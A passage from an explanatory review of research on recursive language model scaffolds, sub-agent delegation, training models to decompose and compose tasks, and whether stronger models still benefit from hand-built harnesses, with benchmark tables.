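On most tasks, when a scaffold kept the input outside the context window, the root agent's runs closely resembled successful training runs. Long RLM runs also resembled short runs of the same task more than runs of other tasks. Some of this similarity is automatic, because text that never enters the root agent's history cannot make two histories differ. The similarity measure also ignores word order and picks the closest match among thousands of training runs.

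A strategy can fail on a long task even when the run closely resembles one from training. In the most similar (0.92) of the six pairs of runs that the researchers print in full, the long run failed. Pi had to say which of two categories was more common in a list of questions. It asked a sub-agent to count the lines with each label using a shell command, even though the file did not give each question's label. The sub-agent answered 12 and 1, which happened to indicate the right category in training. On a file eight times as long, Pi sent the same two requests, got 12 and 1 again, and gave the same answer, which was wrong for that file.

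The second sign is the sub-agents' accuracy, which hardly changed on OOLONG. After training, the RLM's sub-agents labelled 85.6% of questions correctly in short runs, compared with 86.1% before, and 83.7% in long runs, compared with 81.7% before. The root agent therefore seems to have learned to make better use of a skill the model already had. On spam, however, sub-agent accuracy rose from 70.6% to 87.3%, although training never scored the sub-agents' output. The root agent writes their instructions and runs on the same weights, so training it can also change their work.

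Even familiar calls can contain errors, and longer tasks contain more errors. At 83.7% accuracy, about 1,040 of 6,374 labels are wrong. The long OOLONG run still succeeded because it only had to identify the more common of two categories, and their counts, 1,442 and 568, were far apart. A task that needed every label to be right would fail at this length unless something checked the labels.

### Practising single calls in cheap imitations

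Training on the six short tasks carried over only weakly to harder tasks with a different structure. On eight difficult benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-30B's average in the RLM scaffold from 15.3% to 22.3%, about the same as the 22.6% the untrained model scored without the scaffold. The model learned to delegate less, making sub-calls in 35.8% of its runs, down from 49.5%. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B learned to make more sub-calls, but its average rose only from 46.1% to 48.5%.

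If each call in a scaffold is a separate skill, developers can train one kind of call without running the whole task. Zhang and colleagues call this "surrogate harness training". For each benchmark, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 some of the non-test data and several runs by the untrained model. Opus devised a program that should solve the task with Qwen3.8-27B, then built an imitation environment with different content that the same program could solve.

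BrowseComp-Plus requires an agent to combine clues from a collection of 100,195 web documents. One question asks for an author who lived in Granada and Berlin, started a face-painting business and published a book about a dog. The imitation of this task is a generated encyclopedia of about 21,000 articles on invented people, places and works. One of its questions asks for a piece of music about a celestial event by a composer born in June, whose father worked with horses. As in the original, the agent has to search for combinations of clues, follow links between articles and check the result against every clue.

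The sub-agents in this environment are fake. When the root agent sends articles to be read, a program instantly returns the relevant facts. The program makes mistakes on about 3–13% of its judgements and skips any articles after the eighth, so the root agent still has to deal with errors and omissions. With fake sub-agents, RLM-27B, the model this training produced, took an average of 96 seconds per run on BrowseComp-Plus instead of 240, and 50 seconds on OBLIQ-Bench instead of 229. Only three of the eight environments use fake sub-agents. The other five save less time, and one of them is slightly slower than the real task.

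To produce training examples, the researchers had an RLM solve the imitation tasks with Opus's program as a hint. They selected which runs to keep using the environment's score and a check by GPT-5-mini. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B by supervised fine-tuning on 8,015 root-agent runs and, for one benchmark, 1,465 sub-agent runs.

### RLM-27B against the same model without the training

The next table compares a fixed model with three trained versions of it, all in the same RLM scaffold. Scores are percentages. The RL columns show versions trained with reinforcement learning, either on the six short tasks or in the imitation environments without hints.

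| Benchmark | Fixed Qwen3.8-27B | RL, short tasks | RL, imitations | RLM-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongReason (puzzles buried in unrelated text) | 85.3 | 87.7 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| LooGLE v2 (company filings, code and logs) | 51.4 | 52.4 | 60.1 | 82.0 |
| CTC-Bench (matching and grouping many items) | 19.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 39.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (multi-step search) | 64.8 | 64.6 | 67.5 | 64.9 |
| OOLONG-Real (game transcripts) | 33.3 | 46.6 | 49.5 | 43.2 |
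| CorpusQA (statistics from many reports) | 48.4 | 45.5 | 58.1 | 61.6 |
| OBLIQ-Bench (similar mathematics problems) | 13.5 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| ExpertLongBench (forms completed from case files) | 53.1 | 53.8 | 56.4 | 71.2 |
| Average | 46.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 | 58.5 |

RLM-27B scores 12.4 points higher than the fixed model on average, a relative gain of 26.9%. It also delegates more consistently, making at least one sub-call in 97% of its runs, compared with 43% for the fixed model. It reaches the limit of 40 turns in 1% of runs, down from 33%, and its average run takes 6.5 turns, down from 18.4.

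RLM-27B processes about half as many tokens per run, 385,000 instead of 721,000. It reads far fewer tokens but writes more, about 65,000 instead of 15,000. Written tokens usually cost more. If they cost five times as much as tokens read, a run costs only about 17% less, despite using 47% fewer tokens. Most of the extra writing comes from OBLIQ-Bench, where the score improved by less than two points.

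Reinforcement learning in the imitation environments gave a smaller average gain but better scores than RLM-27B on four of the eight benchmarks. It did not make runs more efficient, since the resulting model processed about 814,000 tokens per run. The efficiency therefore seems to come from imitating runs that followed Opus's programs.

It is less clear how much of this is transfer to new tasks, because Opus designed each training environment for one of the benchmarks in the test. The training tasks have new documents and answers but reuse much of the benchmarks' wording. Zhang and colleagues found that every test question in CorpusQA, CTC-Bench and ExpertLongBench shares a sequence of 13 words with the training tasks, as do 197 of 206 in LooGLE v2 and 232 of 577 in OOLONG-Real. No questions in BrowseComp-Plus, LongReason or OBLIQ-Bench do.

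RLM-27B gained an average of 18.5 points on the five benchmarks with shared wording and 2.2 points on the three without it. Other differences between the benchmarks could explain this gap. LongReason, for instance, had little room for improvement. But the pattern suggests that the method works best when developers already know the form of the task. The large gains are good evidence that a model can get better at a known kind of task by practising on invented material, but they are only weak evidence that it will improve at kinds of tasks it wasn't prepared for.

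The comparison also lacks a control in which the fixed model gets Opus's programs in its prompt at test time. The programs might have helped, as written tips helped GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini. Without that test, it is hard to tell how much of the gain required training rather than just a good plan from a stronger model.

### Delegating a learned skill

In their final experiment, Zhang and colleagues test whether an agent can combine skills it learned separately. They chose 87 benchmark tasks on which RLM-27B averages 97.5% and arranged them in 2,000 random chains of four. A correct answer unlocks the next task, and the agent has two attempts at each. If success on one task did not depend on the others, RLM-27B would complete about 90% of the chains (0.975^4) even without second attempts.

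RLM-27B's completion rate was only 55.2% when it worked through each chain in one root-agent history. The researchers then added a function that hands the remaining tasks to a new agent with its own interpreter. That agent solves one task and hands on the rest, so a chain of four tasks reaches depth 3. Describing this procedure in the prompt reduced the completion rate to 47.2%, but training the model on it raised the rate to 77.5%.

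This training used simple invented tasks, such as adding up entries in a ledger or finding the head of a company by following a list of managers. These were unrelated to the 87 real tasks, so the model had learned to delegate work in a way that carried over to new content. This is stronger evidence of transfer than the benchmark scores, although the test favoured RLM-27B by using only tasks it could already solve.

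With the same training, the original Qwen3.8-27B's completion rate fell from 19.3% to 9.9%. That model averages only 57.7% on the individual tasks, and handing on the rest of a chain helps only after the model has solved the current task. In more than half of the chains it failed to complete, it stopped at a task without ever submitting an answer to unlock the next one.

### Can the wrong strategy carry over too?

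If training makes different tasks look alike to the root agent, the agent could also use a familiar plan where it does not fit. Pi's repeated counts and the interpreter-only agent's collapse on OOLONG suggest that this can happen when a task becomes longer. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) looked for the same effect between two tasks of similar length. It is a post for Braintrust, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

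Both tasks use the same collection of emails, which a scaffold can split into chunks. One task is to count the messages with some property, such as containing a link. The other is to count the different senders. Suppose the first chunk holds two messages from Alice, one with a link, and one from Bob with a link. The second holds one message each from Alice and Bob, both with links, and one from Carol without.

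| Question | Chunk 1 | Chunk 2 | Sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many messages contain a link? | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| How many people sent messages? | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Adding the chunk totals works for messages because each message is in only one chunk. It fails for senders because it counts Alice and Bob twice. The right strategy for senders is to collect the names in one list and remove the duplicates.

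Hurley ran Qwen3-30B in the RLM scaffold with and without a public set of additional weights trained for it. If training had taught the model to add chunk totals whatever the question, it should do worse on senders relative to messages. The measure of this is

effect = (trained − untrained score on senders) − (trained − untrained score on messages)

so a clearly negative number would support the prediction.

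Hurley had difficulty making the tasks neither too hard nor too easy. In the first version, the model had to check six properties of each message and work out who had sent it from text that mentioned many other people. The trained model got none of the eight examples of either task right. Hurley then reduced the number of properties to two and stated the sender of each message. On five new examples, both models counted the senders correctly every time, which left no errors to study.

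Thirteen pairs of tasks from the easier version gave scores in a usable range. Hurley ran all of them with two random seeds, which affect only chance variation in the model's output. Scores are percentages, and the effect is in percentage points.

| Seed | Messages, untrained | Messages, trained | Senders, untrained | Senders, trained | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 | −7.7 |
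| 1 | 46.2 | 84.6 | 76.9 | 69.2 | −46.2 |

Seed 1 alone would look like strong support for the prediction, with a 95% interval from −69 to −23 points. With seed 0, the interval runs from −77 to +62. Most of the effect at seed 1 comes from the trained model doing much better on messages, while on senders it got only one more task wrong than the untrained model. The difference on messages also breaks Hurley's advance rule that those scores should stay within 10 points of each other.

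The wrong answers do not support the prediction. Hurley calculated the sum of the chunk totals for each task and checked how often the models' answers matched it. The trained and untrained models each matched it in 2 of 13 tasks with seed 0 and 1 of 13 with seed 1.

The experiment does not rule the effect out either. The prediction requires the root agent to treat the two tasks alike, but Hurley never measured whether it did, and the logs were too incomplete to check afterwards. Answers can also be too high for other reasons. When the untrained model read all the emails in one prompt, with no chunks to add up, it still counted too many senders in seven of ten tasks.

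Hurley suggests a cleaner test that asks only about senders and arranges the same emails in two ways. In the first, all of a person's messages are in the same chunk, so adding the totals is correct. In the second, they are spread across chunks, so adding is wrong. Training a model on the first arrangement and testing it on the second would show whether it keeps adding when it should not.

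## Can decomposition be learned so fully that no scaffold is needed?

The trained models in the previous section still used their scaffolds on longer tasks, and so does RLM-Qwen3-8B, which was trained to imitate a larger model's runs. A more ambitious plan is to use the scaffold only to train the model and then discard it, so that a single call replaces a whole execution tree.

### Iterated amplification

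Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed this plan for tasks such as economic policy, where people can neither demonstrate the right answer nor easily judge one. Their method, iterated amplification, assumes that a person who can't answer a hard question can still split it into easier ones and combine the answers. One round goes as follows:

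1. An expert receives a question and writes a subquestion, which the current model answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, the expert gives a final answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate the expert's choices.
3. The second model takes the expert's place and answers many more questions with the main model's help.
4. The main model trains on these questions and their final answers, without the subquestions.

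The main model can then answer slightly harder questions by itself, so it gives better help with even harder ones in the next round. In practice, all four steps run at the same time.

One of the test tasks uses a table that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number. The model must find where a number ends up after up to 64 applications of the table. A natural split is to halve the number of applications. Suppose the model can already handle four applications, and the question is where 7 ends up after eight. The expert asks where 7 ends up after four and gets 30, then asks where 30 ends up after four and gets 12. The model trains only on the final answer, 12. Once it can handle eight applications in one call, the next round reaches 16, and two more reach 64. Amplification splits each question only once per round, whereas a recursive scaffold that halved the problem down to single lookups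 would need 127 instances for 64 applications.

The other four tasks were also small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program took the place of the expert. The model learned all five tasks without being given correct answers. It learned at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the program could already split every question, so the experiments do not test whether people can split real ones.

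The finished model also lacks the readable steps that Ought valued. Christiano and colleagues expect that the model will generally not follow the procedure used in training and may treat a problem as a whole. This can be more efficient, but people can then inspect only the answer.

System 2 distillation, a method from 2024, applied one round of distillation to Llama-2-70B. The model first answers questions with a slow method that uses several calls or written reasoning, then trains on the final answers that pass a consistency check. One of the slow methods splits the task of judging two chatbot replies into listing criteria, scoring the replies on each one separately and combining the scores. After distillation, the model agreed with human judges more often than the slow method did, and it wrote only four tokens.

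The method failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Only about 57% of the training answers were correct, which may have contributed. More fundamentally, a model that answers immediately has nowhere to write down intermediate results.

### Longer reasoning from training alone

A model can keep its intermediate results without a scaffold by writing them in one chain of reasoning. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, train a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to do this for longer problems. They link GSM8K problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In their example, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. The model gets a reward only if the last answer is right. Training starts with single problems and adds one linked problem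 at a time, up to five, with 200 updates at each length.

The table gives the percentage of chains solved. The last column shows a length that none of the models trained on.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
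| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Training only on chains of five fails because the model rarely earns a reward. At a success rate of 3.6%, about 75% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from those groups. After training on chains of up to four, the success rate on chains of five is 9.2%, and the share of groups without a success falls to 46%.

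The untrained model does worse on chains than its accuracy on single problems would suggest. It solves 82.8% of single problems, so if its errors were independent, it would solve about 69% of chains of two (0.828²), but it solves 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to a separate skill of tracking and reusing earlier results. They model success on a chain of two as *p*² · σ, where *p* is accuracy on single problems and σ represents this skill. By that formula, σ rises from 0.51 before training to 0.79 afterwards, while *p* barely changes.

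A scaffold might improve σ without any training. The prompt already lists the problems in order, so a short program could give each one to the untrained model in a fresh call and insert the answer into the next problem. If the model kept its 82.8% accuracy on each problem, it would solve about 39% of chains of five and 22% of chains of eight, far more than the trained model does. The real figures might be lower, since the inserted numbers can make a problem odd or harder. Motwani and colleagues' baselines are other ways of training the model, and include neither a recursive scaffold nor this simple one.

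Their results on other tests are better evidence for training, because those problems come without a list of steps. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after standard training on single GSM8K problems. On logic puzzles it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas standard training lowered it to 12.4%.

### Practice at combining skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the same question with invented functions that change strings of letters. Suppose *f* reverses a word and *g* doubles its first letter. Then *f* turns "cat" into "tac", and *g*(*f*("cat")) is "ttac". The model first learns what each function does, then practices either single functions or compositions of two through reinforcement learning.

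In Yuan and colleagues' *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, practice on compositions of two functions carried over to longer compositions, but practice on single functions did not. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since the published data sets contain 500,000 training problems for each condition. The test set has about 2,050 problems across eight levels of composition. The skill also transferred to a different kind of task if the model already knew that task's basic steps. Training the model to imitate the same data token by token produced none of these results. The paper compares training methods, so it doesn't show how a recursive scaffold would have performed.

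Other experiments support the distinction between learning skills and learning to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after training on the original, unlinked problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

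Reinforcement learning may need some composed examples to build on. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it improved performance on algebra problems with three to five linked parts only if the model had already imitated solutions to two-part problems. The paper describes this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' model started with compositions of two, which it could sometimes solve by chance, while problems with three to five parts may have offered too few rewards to learn from.

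A problem's structure matters as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to new arrangements of the calculation. The model first learned calculations that divide evenly into two parts, and it remained unreliable when most of the operations were on the right-hand side, as in 3 × (20 − (8 + 5)). A model that writes such an expression from left to right has to commit to "3 ×" before it has worked out the rest. With a recursive scaffold, it could have a sub-agent solve the inner part first.

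### What a single sequence cannot do

Training can make a model better at using one chain of reasoning, but what any model can compute in one chain is limited. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* derives these limits by measuring active context, the longest text the model has to take into account at once. The paper's recursive model has two commands. "Call" pauses the current context and starts a fresh one for a subtask, and "return" sends back only the answer. A program outside the model stores the paused contexts.

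Let *S* be the active context and *n* the length of the input, with *S* at least as large as *n*. The main theorem is

TIME(2^O(*S*)) ⊆ RM(O(*S*), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in *S*. The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with active context proportional to *S* and no limit on recursion depth or total tokens. An ordinary chain of reasoning with the same context can solve only problems that take up to roughly *S*² steps, so it would need exponentially more context to match the recursive model.

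This is possible because a computer's run can be written as a grid with a row for each time step and a column for each memory cell. The first row holds the input, and every later entry depends only on the three nearest entries in the row above. A recursive model can find any entry by calling itself once for each of those three entries and applying the computer's rule to the answers. Each call has to hold the input, a few symbols, and the row and column numbers. In a run of a million steps, each of those numbers takes only 20 binary digits.

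A model that works in one sequence and summarises its history can discard old rows, but it still has to keep the current one, which could be a million cells long. The paper proves that no way of managing a single sequence can solve more than a computer whose memory is proportional to *S*. Recursion can therefore do more, unless every problem solvable in exponential time is also solvable with that much memory. Most theorists believe that some of these problems need more memory, but nobody has proved it. The exponential saving over an ordinary chain of reasoning is thus certain, but the saving over summarising depends on this belief being correct.

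The theorem also makes generous assumptions. It does not count the storage for paused contexts. The run in the example could be a million levels deep, and the number of calls could triple at every level if the system did not store earlier answers. The proof shows that a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, could carry out each step without error, but not that training would find the right weights. Because each call must have room for the input, recursion alone does not help with an input too long to fit in the context. Handling such an input requires context offloading, as in the RLM.

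Training cannot remove the limits on a single sequence, because they hold for any model weights. But these limits matter only when a task needs more working memory than the context window provides. A chain of five school mathematics problems fits easily, and the untrained model's difficulty there is reliability. The paper also proves that, with the same limits on context and depth, a more elaborate scaffold is fundamentally no more powerful than call and return. The scaffold can therefore be very simple, but something outside the model has to keep the contexts separate.

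The paper tests this with the board game Go, using three small models trained from scratch to reproduce a solver's search for a forced win on a 4×4 board. Each model had 3.18 million weights and was trained on the same searches for the same number of updates. The ordinary model kept the whole search in one text, another could erase finished reasoning and keep a summary, and the recursive model used call and return. A search counts as correct only if the model reproduces it in full.

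| Model | Correct searches, familiar lengths | Correct searches, longer than in training | Largest active context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| With summaries | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

All three models were trained, so this is good evidence that separate contexts add something that training in one sequence does not. But the measure is strict. At familiar lengths, all three models named the right winner in more than 96% of positions, though sometimes through an invalid search.

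In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve logic puzzles by guessing one variable at a time and making a recursive call on the simplified puzzle that remains. It solved 98% of easy puzzles, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which it had not trained on. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 88%, 65% and 51%, while guessing would score 50%. This comparison is weaker evidence about recursion, because the larger model had neither the training nor the separate contexts.

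Neither the theorem nor the experiments settle who should choose the splits. In both experiments, a conventional algorithm chose the splits and the model learned to imitate it. A programmer could write the same splits into a scaffold, or a capable fixed model could choose them.

### Alternating between the scaffold and the weights

A model can also keep learning from a scaffold that it continues to use. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) alternate between improving a written plan for a team of agents and training the model on the team's work. In their method, MASS, the plan lists each sub-agent's role and instructions, the order of the calls, and what each sub-agent must report.

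Qwen3.6-27B carries out a plan, compares the result with the best one so far and rewrites the plan. After several rounds, it runs the best plan for each task 18 times, ranks the results itself and trains on the top 15 runs, including the work of both the root agent and the sub-agents. The root agent's training examples leave out the plan, so the model learns to organise a team without one. The updated model then starts the next cycle. The first cycle trained on 119 runs from eight research tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics.

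After training, the model often delegated without a written plan, but it still needed a scaffold with a function for starting sub-agents. Given a task and no plan, the original model delegated in 1 of 110 runs, compared with 48 after one training cycle and 87 after two. On three research tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the trained model's work better than the original's in 53.9% of judgements after one cycle and 69.9% after two.

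Training also improved the model's plans. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out plans written by the first-cycle model, and the results beat those from its own plans in 64% of comparisons. The model also got better at judging finished work, agreeing with the outside judges 93% of the time after two cycles, up from 73%. It had been trained only on examples of doing the tasks, not of planning or judging. Each half of the cycle can therefore help the other, at least for two cycles.

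The gains on public benchmarks are smaller and have less to do with delegation. On MLR-Bench, where agents carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper, the average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10. The model did not delegate in any of the runs, and the score rose because it finished 50 of 60 papers instead of 31. Scores fell slightly on two coding benchmarks, from 62.6% to 61.1% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 37.5% to 35.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

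Simple instructions can supply part of what the model learned. When neither model received instructions, outside judges preferred the first-cycle model's work to the original's 62.4% of the time across 11 research tasks, including the eight used in training. When both received the same general instruction to organise a team, the figure fell to 53.5%.

Detailed plans still helped more than one cycle of training did. Without a plan, the first-cycle model won only 17.3% of judgements against runs by teams that had one. The comparison favours the teams because it uses their highest-ranked runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training had taught the model only part of what the plans provided.

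## Do stronger models make hand-built scaffolds unnecessary?

In Lee and colleagues' work, detailed plans helped Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, more than one cycle of training did. A stronger model might not need the plans. The answer depends largely on which part of a scaffold is meant. Some parts divide the task, as MAKER's prompt does for Towers of Hanoi, while others only give the model tools, memory and a way to start sub-agents.

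### The bitter lesson and the mismanaged geniuses

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against hand-built structure in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation eventually performed better. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale this way. For scaffolds, his argument implies that a programmer's rules for splitting a task will help today's model but limit a later one. Recursion itself is compatible with the argument, since a tree of agents is another way to use computation.

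Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, argue that frontier models are already capable enough for the next leap, but that people organise their calls badly. They write that nearly all scaffolds are human-engineered strategies for narrow problems and often break when the model or the problem changes. They expect the next leap to come from models that split tasks and manage sub-agents themselves. As in the later work on locally in-distribution runs, both the individual calls and the act of splitting the task should be familiar to the model. They think teaching a model to combine calls is a cheaper way to reach unfamiliar problems than scaling it up, because frontier models are so expensive to train further.

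Zhang, Li and Khattab also want learning to replace hand-written decompositions, and they cite the bitter lesson when they recommend using computation to train models to decompose well. But they expect less from larger models than a strict reading of Sutton would, and they leave people the important job of first defining which decompositions a model can express, for example by letting it start sub-agents from a loop in code.

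The main example is Qwen3-4B in an RLM, looking for one of eight similar passages in a million tokens of conversation. The untrained model solved almost none of these tasks. After reinforcement learning on conversations of 32,000 tokens with a single passage to find, it solved all of them. The transfer is impressive, but it may have little to do with managing sub-agents, since the Qwen3-30B RLM later trained on the same kind of task hardly ever used them.

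### Swapping the vendor's scaffold for a generic one

If stronger models need less help, the best of them should perform almost as well in a plain scaffold. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether models perform better in their own companies' scaffolds than in a neutral one called deepagents. Each model attempted the same 80 private coding tasks twice in each scaffold. The table gives success rates in percent and differences in percentage points.

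| Model | Vendor's scaffold | Neutral scaffold | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither scaffold had a clear advantage, but the intervals are wide enough to include a useful one, and Arjmandi warns that the results do not show the two are equivalent. For Opus, the average combines opposite results. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9 points lower than the neutral one on 61 repository tasks and 24 points higher on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a new test. The neutral scaffold was also slower. Opus reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs with it, compared with one run with Anthropic's.

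A larger set of models comes from Ramp, a business software company that ran coding agents both in their vendors' scaffolds and in a generic one with only a command line. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared the losses of 13 models with their scores on a general intelligence index. These are the three largest losses and the three smallest, with success rates in percent:

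| Model | Index | Vendor's scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |

The two strongest models in the table lost almost nothing. But the index accounts for only 30% of the variation among the 13 models, and the trend just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Terra and Wonder have nearly the same index, yet one lost ten points and the other less than one. The Anthropic models did well and the OpenAI models badly, so the pattern could reflect how each company trains its models as much as how strong they are.

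Neither comparison measures how much scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this by running seven models in three scaffolds and repeating many of the runs. On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run with the same scaffold. Changing the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its context, so Opus apparently needed very little from its scaffold on these tasks.

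Liu and Han found large effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The first gap probably arose because OpenCode did not let Qwen continue a reply that had hit the length limit. That is a fault in the scaffold's basic operation, unrelated to how it divides a task.

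Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. Liu and Han's results do not directly contradict this, because their models differ widely in strength and most of their tasks are repairs to a single repository. A strong model can usually finish such a repair in one context window, so sub-agents add little.

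### Where teams of agents help

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied how the agents were organised and kept the tools and prompts the same. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one kind, an orchestrator directs sub-agents, much as a root agent does. In the other three, the agents work independently, discuss the task as equals, or combine an orchestrator with discussion. They tested 180 combinations of model, team and task on four benchmarks, and 80 more on another two. The single agent and each team had the same limit on total iterations, so each team member had fewer than the single agent.

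The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with a team. A change of +80.8% on Finance Agent means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | With an orchestrator | With the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
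| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The crafting tasks are short and sequential. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

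Gandhi and colleagues found their largest gains from recursion in crafting, but their hard tasks were much longer and their model had learned when to delegate. Whether delegation helps therefore depends less on a task's subject than on its length, its structure and the skill of the agent that divides it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimate how the value of a team changes as the single agent improves. In a simplified form of their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

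0.040 − 0.236 · P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that more agents make things worse.

The downward slope is fairly well supported (p = 0.004), but the 45% threshold is much less certain. The 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could move the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The benchmark results also don't follow the rule closely. The best team outperformed a single agent that already solved 63% of office tasks, while an orchestrator lowered performance on command-line tasks, where a single agent solved only 34%. Those last two rows of the table also use only 20 tasks per combination.

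Even if teams of agents do help less as models improve, that decline would apply to one benchmark at a time. Better models reach a point where a team no longer helps on today's tasks, but people then give them harder tasks, on which a single agent scores badly again. In financial analysis, OpenAI's models had the best single-agent score of the three companies' models, 46.5%, and an orchestrator still raised it to 79%.

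### Stronger models can gain more from structure

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that the advantage of a more elaborate scaffold shrank with stronger models on some tasks and grew on others. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in the more elaborate OpenCode. On software repairs, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. The pattern reversed on two benchmarks of more open-ended work. One of them, ProgramBench, asks the agent to rebuild a whole program after studying how a compiled copy behaves. There, only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode, apparently because the weaker ones could not use what it offered.

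The researchers then added one component at a time to mini-SWE-agent and tested each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The changes are in points, from starting scores of 42.9 for Qwen and 45.1 for DeepSeek:

| Added to the minimal scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading and editing files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Sub-agents with roles made for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
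| Context compression | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All the components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The three useful sub-agent roles were studying the original program's behaviour, testing the new program against it, and reviewing the result before submission. Sub-agents with general software development roles, such as architecture design or code generation, lowered both models' scores. These sub-agents also made many more tool calls than the single agent, so extra work alone does not explain why the specialised roles helped.

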